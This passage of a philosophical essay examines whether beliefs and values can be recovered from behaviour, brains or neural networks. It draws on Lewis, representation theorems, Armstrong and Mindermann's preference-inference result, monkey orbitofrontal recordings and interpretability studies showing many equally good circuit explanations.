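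Lewis thought that common-sense psychology supplies principles for this task. Under his Rationalisation Principle, the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour sensible, roughly by the standards of expected utility. Under his Principle of Charity, they should also be reasonable for someone with Karl's evidence and history. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella when the sky is dark. He may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sunshine and want to carry an umbrella in it. Both interpretations satisfy the Rationalisation Principle, but only the first also satisfies the Principle of Charity.

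In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) sets out Lewis's later argument that fitting Karl's evidence and behaviour is never enough to determine his beliefs and values. We can apply Elliott's numbers to a distant galaxy that may be lifeless, contain microbes or contain a civilisation. Nothing Karl ever perceives or does depends on which. On one interpretation, his credences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (the other 0.4 is for there being no such galaxy), and he values the possibilities at 3, 6 and 9. On another, his credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and he values them at 7, 7 and 5. In both cases the three credences add up to 0.6 and the average value, weighted by credence, is 7. Only these two figures affect what Karl does, because his evidence and actions never separate the three possibilities. Asking him about the galaxy wouldn't help, because the interpreter would first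 have to know what his words mean.

Lewis's solution was that some combinations of belief and desire are not eligible, meaning that we can never correctly attribute them to anybody, because a more reasonable combination always fits the behaviour equally well. This is compatible with the claim that agents with the same input-output function have the same beliefs, but it adds a standard of reasonableness for choosing among the interpretations that fit. Elliott points out that Lewis said little about what the standard is.

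Lewis also had an answer to the problem of mistakes. As Elliott explains it, the theory that defines belief and desire describes typical agents, and Karl may be atypical. If his brain is in a state that usually leads people to take umbrellas when it rains, he has the corresponding belief, even if he absent-mindedly leaves his umbrella at home. One awkward consequence is that, like the two indifferent monks, people who would always behave alike could have different beliefs. Another is that comparing Karl with other people does not reveal mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

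### Why representation theorems are not enough

Representation theorems derive credences and utilities from preferences, so they could replace charity only if the interpreter knew how Karl ranks many options. Elliott argues that Karl's choices do not reveal such a ranking. The interpreter can learn from the physical facts what Karl would do if he had different evidence, but the theorems require information about what he would choose if he had different options.

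Suppose Karl goes out for Thai food. He could also have danced like a chicken or sung a power ballad in the street, but both are near the bottom of his ranking. To learn which of these two he prefers, we might ask what he would do if they were his only options. If his beliefs stayed the same, he would still think he could go out for Thai food, and it would be hard to explain why he danced or sang instead. If he learned that he had only two options, he would have to conclude that the world worked very differently from how he had thought, and we might learn little about his present preferences from his choice.

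Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a broader problem in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. They argue that every existing theorem either leaves beliefs underdetermined, demands too much of ordinary people, or relies on information that the interpreter cannot get from the physical facts.

Jeffrey's theory has fairly modest requirements but leaves beliefs underdetermined, as we saw with the employee who was waiting for a letter. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, Karl may think that snow in Copenhagen together with a successful career is more likely than snow in London together with a successful career. They hold that his preferences also fit credences that reverse this order. The example works only if he values the two differently, because Jeffrey's transformation multiplies the credences of equally valuable propositions by the same factor. But many other pairs of propositions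 differ in value.

Savage's theory also requires preferences about acts that nobody could perform, such as one with the same outcome whether humanity survives or a meteorite kills everyone. Bradley's theorem requires preferences about conditionals, which are hard to learn from choices. We can let Karl choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but no choice at the table would show whether he prefers "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" to "if it's beef, there will be beer".

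Decision theory's demands matter because Lewis used the theory to say what it is to have beliefs. If only people who satisfied a strict theory had beliefs, a confused or careless person would have none. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that charity doesn't help at this stage either, because to decide which beliefs are reasonable for Karl, the interpreter must already know what his evidence is and what he believed before he got it.

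Their trilemma assumes that Karl has definite beliefs for the interpreter to discover. A functionalist could accept that many of his beliefs are indefinite. Lewis accepted some indefiniteness, for example in "the confused desires of the compulsive thief", but thought that if the principles left much more open than that, we had not yet found all the principles.

### Mistakes as a third unknown

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the observer an easier task and shows that it is still impossible without further assumptions. The observer knows how the world works and what the person would do in every possible situation, which is the person's complete policy. The observer has to split this policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according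 to how much the person values it. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors.

Suppose Karl passes a kiosk every evening and has two possible actions, buying cigarettes and walking past. He buys on Fridays and walks past on all other evenings. All the following descriptions produce this policy:

| Karl is … | Reward | Planner |
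|---|---|---|
| weak-willed | Walking past is always worth 1 and buying 0 | Takes the best action, except on Fridays, when it takes the worst |
| rational | Buying on Fridays and walking past on other evenings are worth 1, and the alternatives 0 | Always takes the best action |
| anti-rational | Buying on Fridays and walking past on other evenings are worth −1, and the alternatives 0 | Always takes the worst action |
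| a creature of habit | Everything is worth 0 | Ignores the reward, buys on Fridays and walks past on other evenings |
| weak-willed in reverse | Walking past is always worth −1 and buying 0 | Takes the worst action, except on Fridays, when it takes the best |

If Karl is trying to give up smoking, we want the first description, but nothing he does supports it over the others. On the last description, he wants to smoke every day but manages it only on Fridays.

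Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward. So even if we knew everything Karl would do, we couldn't rule out anything he might want. Watching him in more situations doesn't help, since the policy already covers all of them. Listening to him doesn't help either. If he says every Saturday that he regrets smoking, the remark is one more action, and under the other descriptions, it could be a habit or another mistake.

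This matters to anyone who wants to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to an assistant, human or machine, that doesn't know the person's reward function. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall from the best it could have done is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest description is not the right one

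When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Any pair of planner and reward that produces the policy must be at least about as long, because we can recover the policy from the pair with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". But we can build three of the descriptions by adding a little code to the policy. For the creature of habit, we add "ignore the reward" and set every reward to 0. For the rational description, we add "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" and "choose the action with the highest reward". The anti-rational description needs only two more minus signs. All three are therefore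 almost as short as any description could be.

The description we want has to contain more, because it has to identify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. This is easy in Karl's case, but people have many biases that vary in complicated ways. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of somebody's values would have to separate what chocolate is worth to them from the effect of an irrelevant number, and do the same for everything else they buy.

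Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable description. The step may also be wrong. If the shortest program for Karl's policy uses something like a list of his desires, then the description we want may be about as short as the policy. But simplicity would still not select that description, because it would only tie with the three others and with its own reverse, which differs from it by two minus signs.

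One could object that the result depends on the programming language, since a language designed for the purpose could express the description we want in a single character. The proof assumes a language that, like ordinary ones, can express operations such as "choose the highest" briefly.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Choosing the simplest reward function gives us the creature of habit, who wants nothing, and choosing the simplest planner gives us the rational or the anti-rational Karl. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex still lets us combine a habit in some situations with perfect rationality in the rest. Counting running time does not rule out the creature of habit, whose program runs about as fast as the policy itself.

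Lewis's principles do somewhat better. The Rationalisation Principle rules out the anti-rational Karl, but it favours the perfectly rational Karl, who wants cigarettes only on Fridays and never does anything he doesn't want to do. Only something like charity could favour the weak-willed Karl, by treating a steady wish not to smoke as more reasonable than a wish that changes with the day of the week. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles normative assumptions and compare the need for them with Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, and they cannot have learned them from behaviour alone.

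The same difficulty arises when somebody else changes Karl's behaviour. Suppose a clever advertisement gets him to buy cigarettes every evening. We could say that he now wants to smoke every day, or that he still wants to stop and the advertisement has overridden his wishes. Both descriptions fit everything he does before and after seeing the advertisement.

### Recovering an agent's model of the world

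The prospects are better if we know an agent's goals and want to find out what it has learned about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that we can work this out from the agent's policy, provided the agent is good enough at achieving a wide enough range of goals.

The agent lives in a world with finitely many states. Each action moves the world to a new state with a fixed probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, which may consist of several steps in order or a choice between two such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

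Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to learn this probability from an agent's choices without touching the lever. We ask the agent to press a red or blue button to show which result it will try to achieve, then pull the lever ten times. Red means the door opens at most r times, and blue means it opens more than r times. If r is 6, blue succeeds with probability 0.65 and red with probability 0.35, so the best choice is blue. If r is 7, red succeeds with probability 0.62, so the best choice is red. Switching from blue to red between 6 and 7 is optimal if the lever works with a probability of roughly 0.65 to 0.74. With a hundred pulls, the range would be only about 0.01 wide.

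The theorem covers agents that are less than perfect. Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. We can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the failure rate δ is 0.1 and P is 0.7, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. Even if δ is 0.9, the error is at most about 0.02 at the greater depth. But the estimates may be useless for rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the error could be almost five times as large as P itself.

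Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents they had trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which care only about the next step. If such an agent can pull either of two levers to open a door, it only needs to know which is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could extract anything useful about the individual probabilities from such an agent. Their theorem also does not cover agents that cannot see the whole state of the world or agents that choose at random.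 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to both, and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals.

### Why this works for beliefs and not for Karl's values

The two results are compatible because they start from different information. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the policy and the world, but neither the reward nor the planner. In the lever example, we choose the goal ourselves and assume that the agent is good at achieving it. A similar normative assumption about Karl, that he usually gets what he wants, would let us rule out most of the planners in the table.

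Without that assumption, beliefs are as hard to recover as values. An agent might believe that the lever works with probability 0.3 and have a planner that swaps successes and failures. It would have the same policy as a sensible agent with the correct belief.

Richens and colleagues also note that their method recovers how the world really works, because the agent's success guarantees that its policy reflects this. If we assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model of the world, the same method recovers that model, even if it is false. But then we have assumed from the start that the agent has a model and acts on it fairly consistently.

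The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It applies to any system with the right policy, including a lookup table like machine T's, with an entry for every goal and every history. Whether such a table has beliefs about the lever depends on the same considerations as whether machine T has a credence.

The agent does whatever it is told. Its policy contains a detailed model of the world but no information about what the agent would want if nobody gave it a goal.

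### Ku's proposal

Even if Karl's behaviour does not determine what he wants, his brain might. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, June Ku outlines a way to infer what people want from their brains. Ku wants to give an AI system a goal based on people's values, and assumes that we have a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. The first task is to find the decision algorithm that a brain is running, including its credences and utilities.

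Ku requires a translation from brain states to states of the decision algorithm. We must reach the same decision whether we let the brain run and then translate the result, or translate first and let the algorithm run. The conversion between machines A and B has this property. After a fifth toss lands heads, we get 5.18 whether machine A updates its fraction to 5/7 and we convert it, or we convert 4/6 and let machine B update the result. This requirement builds on Chalmers's account of what it takes for a physical system to run a computation.

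Many decision algorithms could pass this test, so Ku ranks them by further standards. A good candidate describes the brain's causal workings much more briefly than a list of every change from one brain state to the next. Its credences obey the laws of probability and it chooses effective means to its ends, which are both requirements of interpretive charity. It also explains as much of what the brain does as possible in terms of decisions.

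These standards count against several of the descriptions of Karl. The anti-rational Karl chooses the worst means to his ends, and if Karl is a creature of habit, his beliefs and desires explain almost nothing he does. The perfectly rational Karl is a stronger candidate because he scores highest on rationality. But the standards also require his strange reward function to correspond to something in Karl's brain, and there may be nothing there that assigns a value to buying cigarettes on Fridays.

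Ku also allows for higher-order utilities, which concern what to value and how to decide. For example, Karl may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. Ku defines Karl's rational utility function as the one he would reach if he made better decisions by these higher-order standards and avoided distortions. A distortion is any change in his values caused by something other than these decisions, such as noise, bias or mere association.

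One commenter objected that "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku replied that the difference depends on the person's own higher-order standards. If Karl's growing taste for tobacco is acceptable by his own higher-order standards, it is not a distortion, whatever anyone else thinks of it. But the interpreter must first use outside standards of coherence and rationality to find out what Karl's higher-order standards are.

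Charlie Steiner, who commented on a later talk by Ku, questioned those outside standards. Ku had suggested that we may attribute a belief about the outside world to a brain if doing so better explains its workings and behaviour. Steiner asked, "better explanation for whom?" A being that knew the position of every particle in Karl's brain could predict him perfectly from physics and would have no use for beliefs and desires. We find them useful because we know less and care about things on a human scale. Steiner would want such a being to model him by his own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire.

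Earlier in the exchange, Ku had said that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right roles. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only particles are real, but it doesn't answer Steiner's question, because someone still has to decide how to weigh compression against rationality when candidate interpretations conflict. Two interpreters who weighed these differently could attribute different desires to the same brain even if they agreed on every fact of neuroscience.

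Steiner also gave an example in which the inside of a system doesn't determine what it aims at. Two thermostats contain identical metal springs that open and close a switch. One switch controls a heater and the other an air conditioner. We can't say what either thermostat is trying to do to the room until we follow the wires. Ku thinks that the simplest systems represent only their own sensory states, and that a system has to reason about the causes of those states before it can represent anything outside itself.

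### Is structure evidence about values or part of what they are?

Sometimes behaviour is clearly just evidence of beliefs and values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds two kings, which with the cards on the table give her a full house that only a pair of tens could beat. But Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win the money and infer from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that he has the tens.

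If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Another estimates the same chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. These programs would act differently if Bob played timidly or Alice had weak cards, so their input-output functions differ. Someone who thinks that values differ only where behaviour differs can therefore use the code as evidence of what Alice would do in hands that nobody has played. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that we can infer what she wants from the code only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and brains don't have labelled variables.

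Karl's case is different because the observer already knows everything he would do, so his brain cannot provide further evidence about his behaviour. If it still shows that he wants to stop smoking, then either his desires are inner states that exist independently of any pattern in his behaviour, as a realist would say, or the definition of desire refers to inner structure. Ku's standards fit the second option, because they define what it is for a decision algorithm to be Karl's.

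Elliott shows how much such a definition could achieve. Suppose that one part of Karl's brain contains his beliefs and another his desires, and that we define each part by how it would combine with others. On the first interpretation of what he thinks about the galaxy, his credences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and his values are 3, 6 and 9. On the second, his credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and his values are 7, 7 and 5. The average value, weighted by credence, is 7 on both interpretations. But the first credences combined with the second values give 6, and the second credences combined with the first values give 4.5. The two interpretations therefore assign different roles to the parts, even though the combined role is the same.

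This still leaves some rival interpretations. If we reverse the first interpretation, so that the credences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the values are 9, 6 and 3, the average is still 7, and no recombination of the parts distinguishes the two. Karl could think a civilisation three times as likely as a lifeless galaxy, or a third as likely, and his brain would work in the same way. Elliott concludes that separating the parts makes the problem less radical but does not solve it.

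In Karl's case, we would look for one process that represents not smoking as better and another that takes over on Fridays. Finding both would count against interpreting him as a creature of habit. It would not by itself show that his Friday smoking is a lapse, because we could also say that the second process contains what he wants on Fridays. On Ku's proposal, whether it is a lapse depends on whether Karl has a higher-order standard that rejects the craving. If he has no higher-order standard, or has two that conflict, an interpreter who knows every detail of his brain will still need a further principle to decide whether he wants the cigarette.

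## Looking inside brains and small networks

Ku's method for inferring Karl's desires assumes a complete causal model of his brain. Nobody has such a model, but neuroscientists can record single neurons while an animal chooses, and computer scientists can examine every part of a small artificial network. We might learn from this evidence what an agent believes and values, or only how its brain or network produces its choices.

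### Mindless economics

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend the view that economics doesn't need brain data. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in their work:

1. Economists should test their theories only against evidence about people's choices.
2. The content of an economic theory consists only of what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.
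3. An economic theory should represent choices, ideally by describing people as maximising some quantity.

If utility only summarises choices, no evidence from the brain could refute a claim about it. Suppose a shopper always picks pears over plums, and an economist says she prefers pears. A scan might show that her brain responds more strongly to plums, but the economist would still be right, because the claim was only about what she picks.

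The claim about content resembles the view that beliefs and values differ only where behaviour differs, but it counts only choices as behaviour, not what people say. Functionalists can also reject the claim about evidence, because a brain recording, like Alice's code in the poker game, might help them predict choices nobody has observed. Clarke similarly argues in *Neuroeconomics and Confirmation Theory* that brain data can be relevant even if economics has very restricted aims.

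Dietrich and List reply that the evidence available to a science can change. Physicists can now detect the Higgs boson, which they once couldn't, and economists may likewise come to use what people say or what their neurons do as evidence. They add that a theory can make claims that go beyond its evidence. Archaeologists study pots and pans to find out how people lived, and two theories about an ancient town could predict the same pots but disagree about who governed it. Dietrich and List think that beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons, a view they call mentalism. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that even standard economics has content that no procedure based on choice could reveal.

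The comparison with archaeology is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unobservable things don't exist. It is less effective against a functionalist. We can understand what it is to govern a town without knowing anything about pots, but the functionalist claims that we can't understand utility apart from a theory about how people choose, because that theory gives the word its meaning.

Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't replace decision theory with neuroscience. They distinguish the mind from the brain and hold that we can't reduce the study of rational action to brain physiology. A mentalist therefore needn't expect to find a person's utilities in one group of neurons.

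Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists for a different reason. We ordinarily might say that somebody drank from a mug because she wanted coffee. But decision theory requires preferences between outcomes that include everything she cares about, such as having coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't late, with enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a mental state for every such outcome, and suggests that we treat preferences as descriptions of choices and use the pattern in those choices to infer simpler attitudes, such as a desire for coffee.

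This interpretation also lets us apply the theory to people who choose from habit, impulse or duty, and to rats and pigeons, without knowing how they decide. Thoma accepts one limited exception. We have to describe the options to fit the agent's beliefs about them, or a change of belief will look like an inconsistent choice.

Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the best interpretation depends on what we want the theory to do. If we want to describe how people choose, we should treat credences and utilities as psychologically real. If we want to say how people should choose, we need the behaviourist interpretation. This seems to conflict with Meacham and Weisberg's objection that the advice to maximise expected utility is empty if preferences define credences and utilities. A behaviourist can answer that the advice is really to meet the conditions of a representation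 theorem, such as not having preferences that run in a circle, and that this isn't empty because people can fail to meet them.

### Neurons that track the value of juice

The best-known study of value in single neurons is Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006). They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices. The amounts varied from one choice to the next, so the researchers could work out an exchange rate between the juices. Harvard's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that takes one unit of grape juice over three units of apple juice half the time, which means that a unit of grape juice is worth three times as much to it as a unit of apple juice.

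The researchers found three groups of neurons. Some track the value of one of the offers, some track the value of whichever offer the monkey chooses, and some track which juice it chooses. With an exchange rate of three to one, and with values in units of apple juice, neurons of each kind would track the following:

| Offer | Monkey usually takes | Value of the grape offer | Value of the chosen offer | Chosen juice |
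|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 1 apple | grape | 3 | 3 | grape |
| 1 grape or 5 apple | apple | 3 | 5 | apple |
| 2 grape or 5 apple | grape | 6 | 6 | grape |

If a monkey values one unit of grape juice as much as three units of apple juice, a neuron that tracks the chosen value should respond equally when the monkey chooses either. Neither the type of juice nor the amount alone predicts the neuron's activity. In a different task, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues found many neurons that encode the difference in value between two options (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, 2019).

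These recordings show that the neurons' activity varies with value, but not that it causes the choices. Causal tests have had mixed results. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in mice that were choosing between juices. The exchange rate between the juices then changed erratically, and the mice chose less consistently.

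But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the middle part of this area in rats and found no effect on their choices. They had found the same for the outer part in earlier work. The method seemed to work, because switching off the middle part did change the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward takes more effort than the last.

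*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but that several other regions also contain value signals. Interfering with those regions affects choices too. The evidence suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex can influence choices, but does not show that an animal always needs it to choose.

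### Do the neurons show that the monkey has utilities?

The researchers inferred the value of grape juice from the monkeys' choices and then looked for neurons whose activity matched that value. A constructivist will say that the monkeys had utilities as soon as their choices fitted the pattern, and that the neurons only show how their brains produce those choices.

Realists hold that utilities are inner states that help to cause choices, so they need more evidence than the choices themselves. For them, the recordings and the successful causal tests are evidence that animals have utilities at all. These results also make it less likely that a monkey works like machine T, which has a separate table entry for every situation. The experiment could have failed to find such neurons, for instance if every neuron had responded only to the amount of liquid or only to the taste.

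It is much harder to see how evidence from neurons could correct the exchange rate inferred from choices. Suppose a monkey treats one unit of grape juice as worth three of apple juice when it chooses, but a group of its neurons responds equally to one unit of grape and four of apple. The researchers would probably conclude that those neurons track something other than value, or that another part of the brain adjusts the signal. A realist could say instead that grape juice is really worth four times as much to the monkey, and that its choices are systematically mistaken. But as with Karl's Friday cigarettes, we would need a further reason to call them mistaken.

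Padoa-Schioppa has himself argued that neuroscience can contribute to economics only through psychology. Neural data can improve psychological theories, which can improve economic models, although he thought it remained to be seen whether they would.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

In 1978, the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour can't show what form our mental representations take. Psychologists were debating whether people imagine an object using something like a picture or something like a description. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object. People took longer to answer when the angles of the two figures were further apart, which suggested that they were rotating a mental picture at a steady speed.

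Anderson pointed out that a description could produce the same results. Suppose the brain stores a list of the blocks and their positions, and rotates every position by a small angle at each step. A large rotation takes more steps than a small one, so this system gives the same answers as the picture and takes just as long.

The argument is quite general. Let s be the code that a theory says the brain stores, and let P be the process that turns it into a new code. Choose any function f that translates each code into a different one without losing information. A rival theory can then say that the brain stores f(s), and that its process has the effect of translating back into the old code, applying P and translating into the new code again. In symbols, the new process is

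P* = f P f⁻¹

where we apply the steps from right to left. If we also adjust the steps that encode what the person sees and produce the response, the two theories predict the same behaviour. Machines A and B are such a pair, with f turning machine A's fraction into a power of 10.

Anderson thought that only decisive physiological evidence could tell us whether people use pictures or descriptions.

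Brains compensate for changes in their codes. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex respond less steeply to value when the range of available values is wider, but that changing the range doesn't change the monkeys' preferences.

Suppose the neurons for each juice fire at most 20 extra times a second, and reach that rate for the largest offer of that juice in the session. If grape and apple offers both go up to a value of 6, an offer worth 3 produces 10 extra spikes a second for either juice. If grape offers instead go up to 12, one unit of grape juice is still worth 3 but produces only 5 extra spikes, while three units of apple juice, also worth 3, still produce 10. If the brain simply compared these spike counts, the monkey would start choosing the apple juice. Since its preferences stay the same, some later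 step must in effect count each spike for grape juice twice.

The recordings revealed this when the monkey's choices alone could not have, which supports Anderson's suggestion that physiology can provide evidence where behaviour can't. But grape juice is worth the same to the monkey in both sessions, just as a credence can stay the same when we rescale the numbers.

### Pylyshyn's reply

Zenon Pylyshyn, who favoured descriptions over pictures, replied to Anderson in 1979 that P* is easy to write down, but a brain has to carry it out with the basic operations and time available. Independent evidence about those operations can let us reject a theory that needs different ones. A theory also becomes less credible if it needs a new adjustment for every task when a rival explains many tasks with the same few operations.

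For example, suppose we know that a coin bettor's chip can only add, divide and compare, and has time for ten operations between tosses. Machine A's method needs only a few operations, but machine B's has to take roots, which would require far more than ten. We could then rule out machine B's method without opening the program, even though both methods recommend the same purchases.

Pylyshyn's reply rules out some theories but doesn't guarantee that only one will remain. It also relies on facts about the machinery. Someone who thinks credences differ only where behaviour differs can accept that the chip uses machine A's method and still say machine B would have had the same credence.

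### Every circuit in a small network

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a monkey's neurons, but small artificial neural networks can be searched exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used such networks to test whether complete knowledge of a system would single out one algorithm. These networks consist of layers of units, and each unit calculates a number, called its activation, from the activations in the layer before.

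Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they aren't both 1 (AND). Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, between the inputs and the output.

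The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task alone. They removed all the units and connections outside each possible circuit and checked whether what remained still computed XOR, and 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical step, and found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

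One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count activations above 0.3 as "yes", the unit computes OR. If we count only those above 0.7, it computes AND.

Méloux and colleagues also started from a chosen algorithm and looked for it in the network. They used interchange interventions, which save an intermediate value from a run on one input and insert it into a run on another. Suppose we run the first XOR algorithm on 1 and 1, but replace the result of its AND step with the result for 1 and 0. The algorithm then outputs 1 instead of 0, because it computes that at least one input is 1 but not both. The match is perfect if, for every such swap, swapping the corresponding activations changes the network's output in the same way.

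The researchers tried two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. So even these causal tests didn't determine which algorithm the network was using, or where.

As network size rose from two to five units per hidden layer, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and networks from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians are probably underestimates, because the researchers left out the densest circuits.

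Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Brains do far more than four things, which might reduce the number of explanations for a brain, but brains are also far larger than these networks.

Méloux and colleagues then trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit through the earlier layers can continue along any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuits or at least 3,209.

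### Matching any network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to its own group of units. But a network may spread one piece of information across many units, so researchers often translate a layer's activations into a new set of numbers before they make a swap, and translate back afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any reversible translation, we can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

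1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. Every layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because the translation can carry out the algorithm itself. Each layer preserves the whole input, so the translation can compute the value of any step in the algorithm, even if the network never uses that value. A swap usually creates a combination of numbers that no real input would produce. The translation can map this combination back to any state, so we choose one that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

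Sutter and colleagues then tested how easily a computer could learn such translations. In one task, a network received four short lists of numbers and had to determine whether the first two lists matched if and only if the last two did. The network's fit with two plausible algorithms became much worse in the third layer when the translations were linear, meaning that each new number was a weighted sum of the old ones. A more flexible translation gave a nearly perfect fit in every layer. It achieved over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks, whose connections were random.

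The other task used Pythia, a family of language models. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. The models tested had from 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and only the two largest sizes learned the task. But with a flexible enough translation, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly.

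An untrained model can't complete the sentence correctly, so the match can't show that it uses the algorithm to do so. When the researchers fitted the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor. The translation apparently depended on facts about particular names rather than on a general method in the model.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the translation. For one algorithm, which copies the first list and then does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every translation the researchers tried. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their most flexible translation.

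### Restrictions on the match

The obvious response is to allow only linear translations. In the largest Pythia model, the linear match became more accurate as the model improved at the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training, which fits the idea that the model gradually learned the algorithm. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations only when there is reason to think the assumption holds. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds that even some linear translations produce false causal pathways, such as one in which a subject's gender seems to control whether a verb is singular or plural.

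*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of the kind of argument Putnam made about rocks, and considers requiring matches to be natural in some sense, to rule out contrived ones. Elliott's account of measurement needs a similar requirement. Both requirements still need an explanation of what makes one match more natural than another.

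Another option is to prefer the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt this would work, because we shouldn't reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit. They suggest that an explanation should instead account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which more interventions narrow down the candidate circuits. A system copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Either unit alone gives the correct output, so there are two equally small circuits, one with A and one with B. If the input is 1 and we set A to 0, the whole system still outputs 1 because of B, but a circuit with only A outputs 0. A circuit with only B fails in the same way when we set B to 0. Only the circuit with both units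 passes every such test.

The example also suggests how to interpret the rats whose choices didn't change. If two brain regions carry the same value signal, switching off one might have no effect even though the brain normally uses both.

Results from larger language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the choices analysts make when looking for circuits, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high.

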